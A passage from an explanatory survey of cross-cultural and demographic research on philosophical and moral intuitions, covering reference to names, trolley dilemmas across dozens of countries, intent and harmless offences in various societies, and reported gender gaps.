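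Genoveva Martí objects to the whole approach, arguing that asking whom John is talking about invites participants to theorise about reference, when the evidence should come from how they use names. Someone who hears about the theft and exclaims "So Gödel was a fraud!" is accusing Gödel, not his victim Schmidt, and so is using the name to refer to Gödel, whatever they would say in a questionnaire.

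Machery and two colleagues responded in 2009 by asking participants in India, Mongolia and France whether a sentence containing the name was true. Their answers largely matched those given to the original kind of question. Martí was still not persuaded, arguing that judging someone else's sentence is different from using the name.

Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, came closer to what she wanted by having participants produce their own statements. They report that the results count decisively against classical descriptivism. They were testing the theory rather than comparing cultures, so there is still little research on whether East Asians and Westerners *use* names differently in Gödel-like situations. People could answer questions about John differently and still use names in the same way.

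### Disagreement at home

Averages for Westerners and East Asians hide how divided each group is. With the meta-analysis figures for the original Gödel design, 55% for Westerners and 36% for East Asians, two randomly chosen Westerners would give different answers about 50% of the time, two East Asians about 46% of the time, and one Westerner and one East Asian about 51% of the time. Knowing that two people come from different cultures therefore tells you almost nothing about whether they will disagree.

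Machery and colleagues noticed this spread in 2004 and wondered whether it arose because individuals differ from one another or because the same person wavers. Their figures suggest that individuals differ, at least within one sitting. If students' answers to the two Gödel-type vignettes had been unrelated, the standard deviation of the scores, which measures their spread, would have been about 0.7 in each group. It was 0.88 for the Western students and 0.84 for the Chinese students, so people tended to answer both vignettes the same way. Li's participants were also consistent, with only 8% of Americans and 11% of Chinese participants giving mixed answers when asked whether Emily was right in four different stories.

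The same people can still give different answers when the question changes. In a second experiment, Li gave 73 Chinese participants one story of each kind, and 44% answered "no" for Emily, 12% for the teacher and 77% for Kermit.

In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues treat variation between individuals, as well as between cultures, as a challenge. Individual variation is harder for a defender of Kripke to avoid, because the Westerners in these studies, most of them American, were themselves close to evenly divided over the case that was supposed to refute descriptivism. Limiting the theory to English names as English speakers use them could address the cultural difference, but not this division.

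## Do people around the world agree about sacrificing one to save many?

Thomson relied on the people she happened to ask. Researchers have since asked roughly a hundred thousand people in dozens of countries about versions of her cases. They found that people agree much more about how the cases compare than about what to do in any one of them.

### What the cases isolate

In the switch case, the one worker's death is a side effect, because the five would still survive if he jumped clear in time. In the footbridge case, the trolley hitting the large man is the means of saving the five, and someone also has to push him, which psychologists call using personal force. When people approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing the man, either difference could be the reason.

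The loop case helps separate objections to personal force from objections to using someone as a means, because the agent needs the man on the side track to stop the trolley but does not have to push him. People who objected only to personal force would treat the loop like the switch, while people who objected only to using someone as a means would treat it like the footbridge. The test is imperfect because many people find it hard to say whether the agent intends the man's death or merely foresees it.

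In 2009 the American psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues used a variant of the footbridge case in which the agent can flip a switch that drops the large man through a trapdoor. His body still stops the trolley, but nobody pushes him. Comparing responses to the trapdoor and the push shows how much personal force matters, while comparing the trapdoor with the ordinary switch case shows how much it matters that the man is used as a means to save the others.

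### The same order in 42 countries

The largest comparison came from a side feature of the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Its "Classic" mode showed visitors the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order, with pictures and a description in one of ten languages, and asked what "the man in blue" should do. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of about 70,000 people from countries where at least 200 people had judged all three cases.

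On average across countries, 81% of people chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries, which makes it one of the clearest shared patterns in this field.

In an earlier project called Many Labs 2, people significantly preferred the switch to the loop in only 11 of 19 countries. In two countries the answers leaned slightly the other way, but typically with only about 39 people per case. The gap between switch and loop is small, so it will sometimes disappear or even reverse by chance in samples of that size. In Awad's data, this gap varied less among countries with larger samples. But the gap between loop and footbridge varied most among the countries with the largest samples, where chance matters least, so people in different countries probably do differ in how much worse they think the shove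 is.

Everybody Thomson asked about the footbridge case said that it would be wrong to push, but about half of these participants said that the man in blue should push. Because the average is so close to 50% and countries vary widely around it, the majority favours pushing in some countries and opposes it in others. Every country still shows the same pattern across the three cases.

The participants were not typical of their countries. Of the about 20,000 who filled in an optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. They also leaned left and were not very religious. Young graduates who enjoy online moral puzzles may have more in common with one another than with their neighbours, so the study could overstate how much whole populations agree. Awad and his colleagues concluded that the common order probably comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural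 norms. This is plausible but they did not test it, and a norm that many cultures share could produce the same order.

### Does personal force matter everywhere?

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene's experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they sorted into Eastern, Southern and Western groups. They registered their analysis in advance. Each participant rated, from 1 to 9, how acceptable a sacrifice was in one trolley story and in one speedboat story with the same structure.

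| Countries | Fall in rating when the agent uses force | Extra fall from force when the victim is the means |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | None (0.11 the other way) |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Western | 0.59 | 1.23 |

These figures are for the trolley stories. The middle column shows that personal force lowered ratings in all three groups, and by at least as much outside the West as within it. The speedboat stories gave the same result. The team also found strong evidence in every group that people were less accepting of the sacrifice when the victim's death was the means of saving the others.

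The last column concerns Greene's subtler claim that force matters more when the victim is also the means of saving the others. Bago and his colleagues clearly confirmed this only in Western countries. The Southern result fell just short of the standard of evidence they had set in advance, and the Eastern result was inconclusive. This is not good evidence that the pattern is missing in the East, because the Eastern group had only 323 usable participants. The team had planned for 1,800 in each group, and the Southern group had 690.

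The samples shrank because the main analysis left out 80.6% of participants. The team had decided to exclude anyone who already knew about dilemmas of this kind, which was more than half of all participants. Others failed attention checks or found the stories confusing, which happened about twice as often in Eastern countries as in Western ones. When the team put everyone back in, the extra effect of force appeared in the Eastern trolley data too, though still not in the speedboat stories. The basic effect of force appeared with or without the exclusions.

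### Why are people in some countries readier to sacrifice?

Awad and his colleagues thought that countries might differ partly because of relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can leave old relationships and form new ones. Earlier experiments had shown that people place less trust in someone who endorses sacrifice in a trolley problem. Where friends are hard to replace, people may avoid expressing, or even holding, an opinion that puts their friends off.

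Consistent with this idea, people were more willing to sacrifice one to save many in countries with higher relational mobility. Across the 23 countries with a measure of it, the correlation was 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. Squaring these correlations shows that relational mobility statistically accounts for between 31% and 45% of the variation between countries. The association remained when the team controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity.

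However, Asian countries produced most of the effect, and the team had data on relational mobility for only six of them. The theory could also have predicted the opposite. As the team acknowledged, people in a fluid society compete harder to attract new partners, which might make them more careful to seem trustworthy. The experiments on trust had also been done only in Western societies. In a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, co-author Iyad Rahwan said it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

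Individualism has been a weaker explanation. Bago and his colleagues expected people in collectivist countries, where the group tends to come before the individual, to be less accepting of sacrificing one person to save many, but found no evidence of this. They also expected collectivists to react more strongly to the combination of force and using someone as a means, but the planned tests were inconclusive.

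### China and the West

Most research on differences between countries has compared Chinese participants with Western ones. For *Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas* (2012), Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö surveyed 3,000 randomly selected people in the United States, Russia and China, so their sample is much more representative than those of later online studies. In the switch case, 81% of Americans, 63% of Russians and 52% of Chinese participants favoured acting. In the footbridge case, 39% of Americans and 22% of Chinese participants did. Americans and Chinese participants therefore differed in how many favoured acting in each case, but not in whether a majority did, although the Chinese majority in the switch case was very narrow.

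The American and Russian participants said whether the agent "should" flip the switch, while the Chinese participants said whether doing so was "morally permissible". Permissibility is the weaker claim, so if people answered consistently, the Chinese wording would have drawn more agreement and made the gap look smaller than it was. A later study showed that people do not always answer moral questions this consistently.

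Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014), in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, built a trolley problem with real but mild consequences. Participants at the University of Leicester in England read about children in a Ugandan orphanage and learned that the researchers had set aside money for a meal for each child. A ball then rolled across a screen towards photographs of five of the children, who would lose their meals if it hit their pictures. Participants had 11 seconds to click a switch that would send the ball towards a sixth child instead. The researchers deducted the lost meals from their donation.

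Among British participants, 80% clicked, compared with 49% of Chinese participants. Studying abroad in a second language does not explain the Chinese result, because 69% of the other foreign participants who were not native English speakers clicked. The Chinese majority technically made the opposite choice from the British majority, but only by one person, with 31 declining to click and 30 clicking.

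In a second experiment, 55 British and 45 Chinese participants read three stories in their own languages with no time limit. One described the orphanage task, another the ordinary switch case with a train, and the third a game show in which a ball was about to eliminate five contestants, costing each of them £100.

| Story | Would act: British | Would act: Chinese | Morally wrong to act: British | Morally wrong to act: Chinese |
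|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orphans' meals | 91% | 73% | 31% | 36% |
| Train | 76% | 64% | 45% | 36% |
| Game show | 64% | 33% | 15% | 16% |

The game show produced a reversal in what people said they would do, but few people in either group thought acting would be morally wrong. Two thirds of the Chinese participants would not press the button, yet 84% did not consider pressing it wrong. The British answers about the train also suggest that asking people what they would do is different from asking what they think is wrong, since 76% would pull the lever and 45% thought it wrong to do so.

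Other studies fit this division. Gold and her colleagues describe an experiment by Adam Moore and others that found no significant difference between Chinese and American ratings of how "morally acceptable" the actions were in 24 dilemmas. John Mikhail likewise found no difference when he asked Chinese immigrants to the United States about permissibility. Awad and his colleagues, who asked what the man *should* do, found Chinese participants much less willing to sacrifice than Americans. So Chinese and Western people may differ mainly on whether they should step in, and less on whether stepping in is wrong. But Chinese participants did rate the switch in the orphanage task lower on a graded scale from wrong to right, and a sample of 100 could easily miss a moderate difference in yes-or-no verdicts.

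The reasons people gave also suggest that attitudes to intervening matter. Of the 16 Chinese participants who would not divert the train, five mentioned destiny, fate or nature, and three said they had no right to decide. The most common reason among the 13 British participants who refused was that they did not want the responsibility. Chinese participants also agreed more strongly that it is best to let events run their course. But they were asked about this after the dilemmas, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

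For *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), researchers at University College London asked 94 English and 94 Chinese people how likely they would be to sacrifice one person to save several, and how many people out of 100 would find this morally acceptable. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone. The Chinese participants were less willing than the English to flip the switch, but about equally unwilling to push. The two groups gave similar estimates of what other people would accept, so expecting more disapproval does not explain the Chinese participants' greater reluctance. The researchers suggest that the Chinese participants may have given more weight to those who would disapprove. The overall difference between the groups was not significant, and the Chinese sample was 13 years younger on average and included more women, who tend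 to be less willing to sacrifice one person to save others.

The choice of countries also affects how large the divide between East and West looks. In Awad's data, people in the United States were among the most willing in the West to sacrifice one person to save many, while people in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East. Comparing only these countries exaggerates the divide. Asian countries also differed widely among themselves.

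### Villages in Mexico, Nicaragua and Papua

The online studies included only people who could read and had a computer or a phone. A few researchers have presented the dilemmas to people in small rural communities, where the results are less uniform.

Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser studied the moral judgments of rural Maya in Mexico, about 30 people at a time, for *Mayan Morality* (2010). Like people elsewhere, these participants judged harm more severely when it involved contact and used the victim as a means. But they did not share the view of many Western participants that causing a death is worse than letting one happen. In one pair of stories, a truck is heading for five people, and a man's body would stop it if he stepped into its path. A bystander either calls him into the road or sees him about to walk into it and says nothing. The Maya participants judged the two about equally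 bad.

The absence of this pattern matters for philosophy because Foot's solution to the trolley problem depends on the difference between killing and letting die. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Abarbanell and Hauser suspected that the close ties and obligations of village life explained the absence, because someone who stands by while a neighbour dies has failed in a duty to that neighbour.

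*Small-scale utilitarianism* (Winking and Koster, 2021) looked for the same thing in a Nicaraguan village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people, who live mainly by farming. Because trolleys are unfamiliar there, the study added stories about a cattle stampede, in which a man could close a gate to redirect the herd or push someone into a gap in the fence to stop it.

The villagers were unusually willing to sacrifice one person. About 94% would flip the switch or close the gate, 78% would push the man off the footbridge, and 62% would push the man into the gap. These rates were higher than those in all 42 of Awad's countries, except that Vietnam's footbridge rate was slightly above the village's 62%.

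When 120 villagers rated such actions from "very bad" to "very good", they too made no clear distinction between calling a victim over and failing to warn him. Unlike the Maya participants, they considered both good. The evidence on pushing is mixed, because the switch and the push were rated almost equally, at 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5, but villagers had clearly shown the usual preference for the switch when they said what they would do about the stampede. The villagers also differed from other populations in their overall level of approval.

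The measurements were also unstable. Among 47 villagers who answered twice, the share who would not act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. But the comments they volunteered suggest that they understood the dilemmas and took them seriously. One pointed out that burying five people is a lot of work for the community. Another said that there are few Mayangna, so five deaths would be a great loss.

The Yali of Papua, Indonesia, are at the other extreme. Winking and Koster report that Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues found them less willing to sacrifice one man for five than any population studied before. Few Yali chose to do it, whereas most people elsewhere do. Sorokowski's team attributed this largely to fear that the dead man's relatives would take revenge. If so, the Yali expected the sacrifice to lead to more killing, so they were not weighing one death against five. They may have disagreed with other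 participants about what would happen next, rather than about whether one may kill one person to save five.

### Choosing whom a driverless car should kill

In the Moral Machine's main game, a driverless car's brakes have failed, and the visitor must choose which of two groups to spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), an earlier paper by Awad and colleagues, drew on 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

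The website generated the dilemmas at random, varying nine features, including the victims' age, sex, social status and number, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected decisions, averaged over all the others. For example, if visitors spared the younger group in 75% of the choices between young and old and the older group in 25%, youth would score 50 points, the difference between the two. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

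The team then calculated these nine scores for each of 130 countries and grouped countries with similar scores using a statistical procedure, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan and several Islamic countries, and the Southern one included Latin America and France. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for people over pets was weaker in the Southern one. The clusters differ mostly in how strong the preferences are. They are also weak evidence that countries fall into distinct groups, because this kind of procedure will sort any set of countries into groups, even if they vary gradually.

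The visitors were volunteers and, as in the Classic mode, disproportionately young men. A more basic objection is that the game made people choose. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that someone who must choose between saving a man and saving a woman may appear to value one sex more even if they value both equally. When Bigman and Gray let participants say that the car should treat the two equally, most chose that answer. The game can show which way people lean when they have to choose, but not whether they think a car should consider sex or status at all.

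### Personality and generation

People within one country also differ in their willingness to sacrifice one person to save many, and some of this variation is linked to personality. Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues studied this link in *'Utilitarian' Judgments in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Do Not Reflect Impartial Concern for the Greater Good* (2015). Psychologists often call this willingness "utilitarian", after the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. But in a study of 194 people, those more willing to sacrifice tended to have more psychopathic traits, such as a lack of empathy, though below clinical levels. In another study, of 283 people, they tended to identify less with humanity as a whole.

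Bago and his colleagues found a related split in their much larger international sample, where they measured two parts of utilitarian thinking. Acceptance of sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with a general willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others, but at only 0.05 to 0.20 with equal concern for everyone's welfare. One person may therefore approve of pushing the man because he cares a great deal about the five, and another because he is not much troubled by harming the one. The correlations are too weak to predict an individual's verdict, and they do not imply that most people who would push have psychopathic traits.

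Age matters as well. Ivar Hannikainen, Edouard Machery and Fiery Cushman examined its role in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?* (2018), with samples of 4,134 and 9,337 people in two of their studies. Awad and his colleagues cite this work as showing that acceptance of sacrifice in footbridge-type cases has risen steadily over recent decades, reaching about 45% to 60% among people born after 1990, none of whom were alive when Thomson published her article in 1985. This may help explain why so many of the young participants in Awad's study chose to push.

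## Do societies and social classes differ over intentions and harmless offences?

Researchers have asked people in many societies and in different social classes whether they excuse accidents and whether they think an act can be wrong when it harms nobody. Trolley stories can't test either question, because their characters act on purpose and somebody dies whatever they do. Some groups gave opposite answers.

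### Accidents in ten societies

Western participants judge a deliberate harm more harshly than an accident with the same result, and psychologists widely assumed that everyone does. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016). Two of the societies were Western, one in Los Angeles and the other in Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. The other eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or small farmers, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

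Participants heard about someone who hits another person, takes another person's bag, poisons a village well or eats a forbidden food. In some versions he means to do it. In others he does it by accident, as when he trips and hits someone or mistakes the bag for his own. Other versions don't state his intention but give him a motive for or against the act, for instance by making the bag's contents expensive or worthless. Both kinds of change had similar effects, so the team combined them and compared "high-intent" stories with "low-intent" ones. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what others would think of the person.

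Across the ten societies, high intent made the odds of a rating one step harsher about 5 times as high. The odds were 20 times as high for theft and 7 times as high for poisoning, but only 1.5 times as high for the food taboo, where the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It made no significant difference overall among the Himba or on Yasawa, and little or no difference among the Hadza in the theft and poisoning stories.

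These results for single societies are fragile. Each participant heard only one version of each act, so a result for one act in one society compares roughly 16 people with 16 others. Ratings of the poisoned well may also have hit a ceiling, which could hide a difference between accidental and deliberate poisoning. Barrett told Scientific American that people thought the act so bad that it "maxed out" the scale whether or not it was deliberate.

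Combining the three ratings may also obscure differences between them. In *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, on the website Cognition and Culture, Hugo Mercier pointed to supplementary data suggesting that Yasawans did weigh intention when they judged badness and punishment, while their answers about reputation showed the opposite pattern. This would fit wider evidence, reviewed in *Mental states* by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), that the weight people give to an agent's state of mind depends partly on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment.

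A second study found a milder version of the Yasawa result. McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies*, compared indigenous Fijians on Yasawa with Indo-Fijians and North Americans. According to Barrett and Saxe's review *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), the Yasawans judged accidental harms more harshly than the other groups. But when the experimenters first prompted participants to think about people's thoughts, the Yasawans' judgments shifted the most. In parts of the Pacific it is improper to speculate about what someone else is thinking, a norm that anthropologists call opacity of mind. Yasawans can evidently take intentions into account, but they may not usually attend to them.

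Barrett's team also tested excuses for hitting someone. Self-defence softened judgments nearly everywhere, including on Yasawa, and so did necessity, as when a man hits someone to get at a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes softened judgments a lot in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but not on Yasawa. The attacker's sincere belief that hitting a weak person would toughen him up didn't soften judgments in any society. An onlooker can see a fire or an attack, but has to infer a mistake or a mental illness, so the excuses accepted almost everywhere may be those that require the least guessing about minds.

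The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected, in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, that a habit of considering intentions can be universal and still be expressed differently from place to place. Most of the data fit that description. Intent shifted judgments in the same direction in most of the ten societies, but much more in some than in others.

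### Do strong family ties make intentions matter less?

In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) looked for an explanation in kinship intensity, or how much family organises people's lives. They scored the ten societies on nine practices, including cousin marriage, polygamy, clans and extended-family households.

They argue that where people choose their friends and associates from a large pool, it is useful to know whether someone meant to cause harm, because this helps predict what that person will do next. Where relatives are allies for life, this knowledge is less useful, and judging people only by the outcomes of their actions may help keep the peace within the group. Strong kin groups might also make people less interested in the intentions of outsiders.

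| Act | Extra severity for high intent | Change in this gap as kinship intensity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.94 | −0.53 |
| Hitting | 0.81 | −0.30 |
| Poisoning | 0.60 | −0.22 |
| Food taboo | 0.26 | −0.11 (not significant) |

All figures are in standard deviations of severity. The middle column applies to a society with average kinship intensity for this sample, and the last column shows how much the gap changes with each additional standard deviation of kinship intensity.

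The theory fits three of the four acts, but ten societies are very few for such a test. Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa had the weakest kinship, so anything else that sets them apart from the other eight, such as courts or long schooling, could produce a similar trend. Curtin and her colleagues say that the two societies with the strongest kinship judged high- and low-intent harms similarly harshly. That fits Yasawa, where the gap was only 0.08, better than the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, where it was 0.85, more than half the gap of 1.35 in Los Angeles.

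The team also searched older ethnographies for strict liability, the rule that a person is responsible for a harm whether or not he intended it. Of 38 societies with enough evidence, 16 clearly had such a rule and 10 had something like it. The Gikuyu of Kenya, for example, treated murder and manslaughter the same way. Strict liability was somewhat more common where kinship was stronger, but the estimate was so imprecise that there may be no link. Most of these rules concerned revenge or compensation for a death, which is different from judging an act wrong. A driver who accidentally dents a parked car, for instance, has to pay for the damage even if nobody thinks the worse of him.

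### The chairman who did not care

Moral opinions can also affect whether people call an act intentional. In 2003 Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money. The programme goes ahead, and the environment suffers. In another version, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

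82% of Knobe's participants said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally (recounted in Robbins, Shepard and Rochat, 2017, *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*). This difference is called the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect. It is puzzling because the chairman's attitude is the same in both stories. If "intentionally" described only his state of mind, the answers should be the same too.

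Robbins and her colleagues gave 348 people in eight cultures a farming version of the story, replacing the chairman with a village chief where that made more sense. The usual pattern was clear in the United States and South Korea and among Mexican workers on a coffee plantation. It was weaker in Honduras and Costa Rica and among Guatemalan migrant workers, but none of those three groups had more than 35 people.

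In Samoa the pattern was reversed. About half of the Samoans gave the same answer to both versions, but of the 37 who did not, 27 said that the chief helped intentionally and did not harm intentionally. Researchers rarely find such a reversal. In most of the cultural differences over knowledge and trolley cases, changing the story affects one group's answers more than another's, whereas here it shifted Samoans' and Americans' answers in opposite directions.

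The evidence from Vanuatu, the other Pacific society in the study, is weaker than the paper suggests. Of the 28 people there who changed their answer, 18 changed it in the same direction as in Samoa. Robbins and her colleagues report a p-value below 0.01, but a standard two-sided test on those numbers gives about 0.18. The ratings of praise and blame are more persuasive, since people in both places gave the chief more praise for helping than blame for harming.

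The chief's rank seems to be part of the reason. In Samoa, 92% said that a chief had helped intentionally, but only 42% said so of a commoner who did the same. In Vanuatu the figures were 89% and 56%. Robbins and her colleagues suggest that blaming a chief has more serious consequences in a small community than blaming a chief executive has in New York. That fits the blame ratings, which were lower for chiefs than for commoners. It fits the answers about intention less well, because people were equally likely to say that chiefs and commoners had caused harm intentionally, and rank affected only their answers about help. The title itself was not the cause, since American students who read about a "High Chief" showed the ordinary Knobe effect.

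*Intentional Sin and Accidental Virtue?* (2017), by Cory Clark and three colleagues, reports four experiments comparing Indians with Americans. They expected the groups to differ over help because Indians more often regard helping others as a duty. In a summary of the work, Clark reports that roughly 80% to 85% of both groups said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, but that Indians were about five times as likely as Americans to say that he intentionally helped it. The groups did not differ over morally neutral side effects, such as a new company logo, so Indians were not simply more likely to call any side effect intentional.

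Robbins and her colleagues cite this as another reversed Knobe effect. Clark's summary describes a smaller difference, with the two countries agreeing about harmful side effects but not about helpful ones.

### Offences without victims

Breaking a food taboo was the only act in Barrett's study for which intent made little difference to people's judgments. This may be because people condemn such acts even when they are accidental. Curtin and her colleagues suggest another possible reason, that people in places like Los Angeles saw little wrong with breaking the taboo even deliberately, so they had little to excuse when it was an accident.

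Psychologists had already disagreed about whether such acts are wrong at all. In the 1980s the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated many rules about food and dress as universal moral obligations. Elliot Turiel and other critics replied that people there might see harm where Americans did not. For example, local custom forbids widows to eat fish. Americans see this as an arbitrary convention, but people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish would inflame a widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. Both groups might therefore agree that hurting a spouse is wrong and disagree only about the effects of eating fish.

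Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to rule this out with stories about acts that were offensive but harmless. A woman cuts up her national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave, then doesn't. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it.

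The team interviewed 180 children and 180 adults. The adults included 30 people from a higher and 30 from a lower social class in each of three cities, Philadelphia, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south of Brazil, and Recife in the poorer northeast. Interviewers asked whether the person should "be stopped or punished in any way". They also described two countries, one where people often did this and one where they never did, and asked whether either country had a bad custom. Anyone who said yes was treating the act as wrong everywhere, not just as a breach of local manners.

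To control for perceived harm, the interviewers asked after each story whether anyone was hurt, and who. Participants named a victim other than the person acting in only 13% of cases, and the six groups did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm of any kind. The team then repeated the analysis using only answers from people who said the act hurt nobody but would bother them to see. The table gives those figures in brackets.

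| Group | Stop or punish | Wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 63% (65%) | 70% (76%) |
| Recife, higher class | 35% (47%) | 26% (33%) |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 57% (60%) | 64% (79%) |
| Porto Alegre, higher class | 34% (41%) | 29% (28%) |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 63% (78%) | 63% (60%) |
| Philadelphia, higher class | 19% (16%) | 14% (10%) |

Judgments differed much more between classes within each country than between Brazil and the United States, as Haidt later wrote. In every city, the lower-class group mostly called the acts universally wrong and the higher-class group mostly did not. The difference between the two countries was significant only for the stricter version of the second question. A study that had compared only university students in the two countries would have missed most of the disagreement.

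The lower-class participants were selective in what they condemned. In Philadelphia, only 10% of them thought it universally wrong to ignore a school's uniform rule. The students sometimes condemned harmless acts too, and 57% of those in Porto Alegre said the act in the chicken story was wrong everywhere.

The meaning of "class" in these results is less clear. All the higher-class adults were university students, so education may matter more than money. In Philadelphia every higher-class participant was white and every lower-class participant was black, so race may account for part of the gap there. Race cannot explain the gap in Porto Alegre, where everyone was white, though that gap was smaller on three of the four measures in the table. The lower-class adults in Porto Alegre were also recruited from the maids, gardeners and other workers in the homes of participating students, and they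 may not have wanted to sound permissive about incest or flags in front of an interviewer from the students' university.

Asking people about harm also cannot detect every harm they sense. Someone may feel that a brother and sister will have trouble later because of what they did, without being able to say who will suffer. But if people condemned these acts only because they saw a victim, most of the condemnation should have disappeared from the stricter figures, and it did not. Haidt and his colleagues found that among those who moralised the acts, feeling bothered predicted the verdict better than seeing harm did.

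### Class and the footbridge

Class may also affect sacrificial dilemmas. In *For Whom Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, Côté, Piff and Willer (2013) gave the footbridge and switch cases to 277 Americans online and measured class by asking how well off they were and had been as children. Better-off participants were more likely to call it appropriate to push the man off the footbridge, but no more likely to approve of hitting the switch. The link did not depend on age, sex, ethnicity, religiosity or politics.

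Côté and his colleagues think that richer people feel less empathy for the victim, which would matter most when the harm is up close. In a second study, upper-class participants were more willing to take resources from one person to benefit several others, and their lower empathy for the person who lost out accounted for this difference. In a third, encouraging participants to empathise with that person weakened the link between class and willingness to take the resources.

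Babcock, Li and colleagues (2017) repeated that last experiment twice, with large samples and preregistered plans, in *Two replications of an investigation on empathy and utilitarian judgement*. They did not find the effect in the first replication, but the second produced a pattern like the original. After combining their results with the original ones, they concluded that the effect might be as robust as Côté's team had reported. Since participants in this experiment redistributed money, the replications provide little evidence about whether richer people are more willing to push a man off a bridge.

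### Are differences in values differences in intuition?

Much recent research on moral differences uses questionnaires about values instead of stories. The best known questionnaires come from moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop. The theory traces moral judgment to a small set of concerns that cultures develop in different ways. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) used data from 25 populations to build a new version of the main questionnaire. It covers care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match contributions), loyalty, authority and purity.

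In the original questionnaire, people rate how relevant various concerns are when they decide what is right or wrong, and how far they agree with general statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." That is almost exactly the issue in Haidt's stories, but agreeing with a principle is different from judging a case. A student might reject the statement on liberal grounds and still think the man with the chicken did something wrong, while someone who accepts it might not find the family's dinner disgusting. Differences in these scores suggest where judgements of cases might differ, but researchers need to ask about specific cases to find out whether they do.

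The scores are also hard to compare between countries. Atari and his colleagues cite a study in which a short form of the original questionnaire worked too differently across 27 countries for meaningful comparison. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) reports finding the same five concerns in 30 societies. Both findings can be right, because answers may fall into the same five groups everywhere even if people in one country tend to pick higher numbers than equally committed people in another.

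In an early comparison using the original questionnaire, people in Asia cared more about loyalty and purity than Westerners did. The differences were small, and everyone answered in English on an American research website.

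## Do women and men have different intuitions?

Women and men grow up in the same families and attend the same lectures, so a gap between their intuitions would need a different explanation from a gap between countries. Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Gender and Philosophical Intuition*, drew on more than a dozen studies in which American and Canadian women and men judged philosophical cases differently. They suggested that these gaps help explain why so few professional philosophers are women.

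Neither the gaps nor the explanation has held up well. But research on moral dilemmas does find differences between women and men, mainly in how they react to causing harm.

### The reported gaps

Buckwalter and Stich became interested in this question when they heard about an experiment by Starmans and Friedman at the University of Waterloo. In one story, Peter leaves his watch on a table and takes a shower. A burglar steals the watch and puts a cheap plastic one in its place. Participants were asked whether Peter really knows that there is a watch on the table, and 71% of the women said that he does, compared with 41% of the men. A similar story about a woman and her ring produced a larger gap, with 75% of women and 36% of men saying that she knows.

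Geoffrey Holtzman had found gaps between women and men on other topics. He described a universe in which the laws of physics and earlier events fix everything that happens, and asked whether a person there is free to choose whether to murder someone. Among women, 63% said yes, compared with 35% of men. He also described a man who knows all of science but has never eaten an apple, and 39% of men and 17% of women thought he could know what apples taste like.

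Buckwalter and Stich ran experiments of their own on four textbook cases:

- **Brain in a vat.** George looks at his legs and concludes that he is not a bodiless brain wired to a computer simulation. Does he know this?
- **Twin Earth.** A distant planet is just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes is a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. Do people on the two planets mean the same thing by "water"?
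- **Chinese room.** Jenny knows no Chinese but answers notes in Chinese by following a manual. Does the system made up of Jenny and her manual understand the notes?
- **The plank.** A drowning sailor pushes another off a plank that can hold only one. How blameworthy is he?

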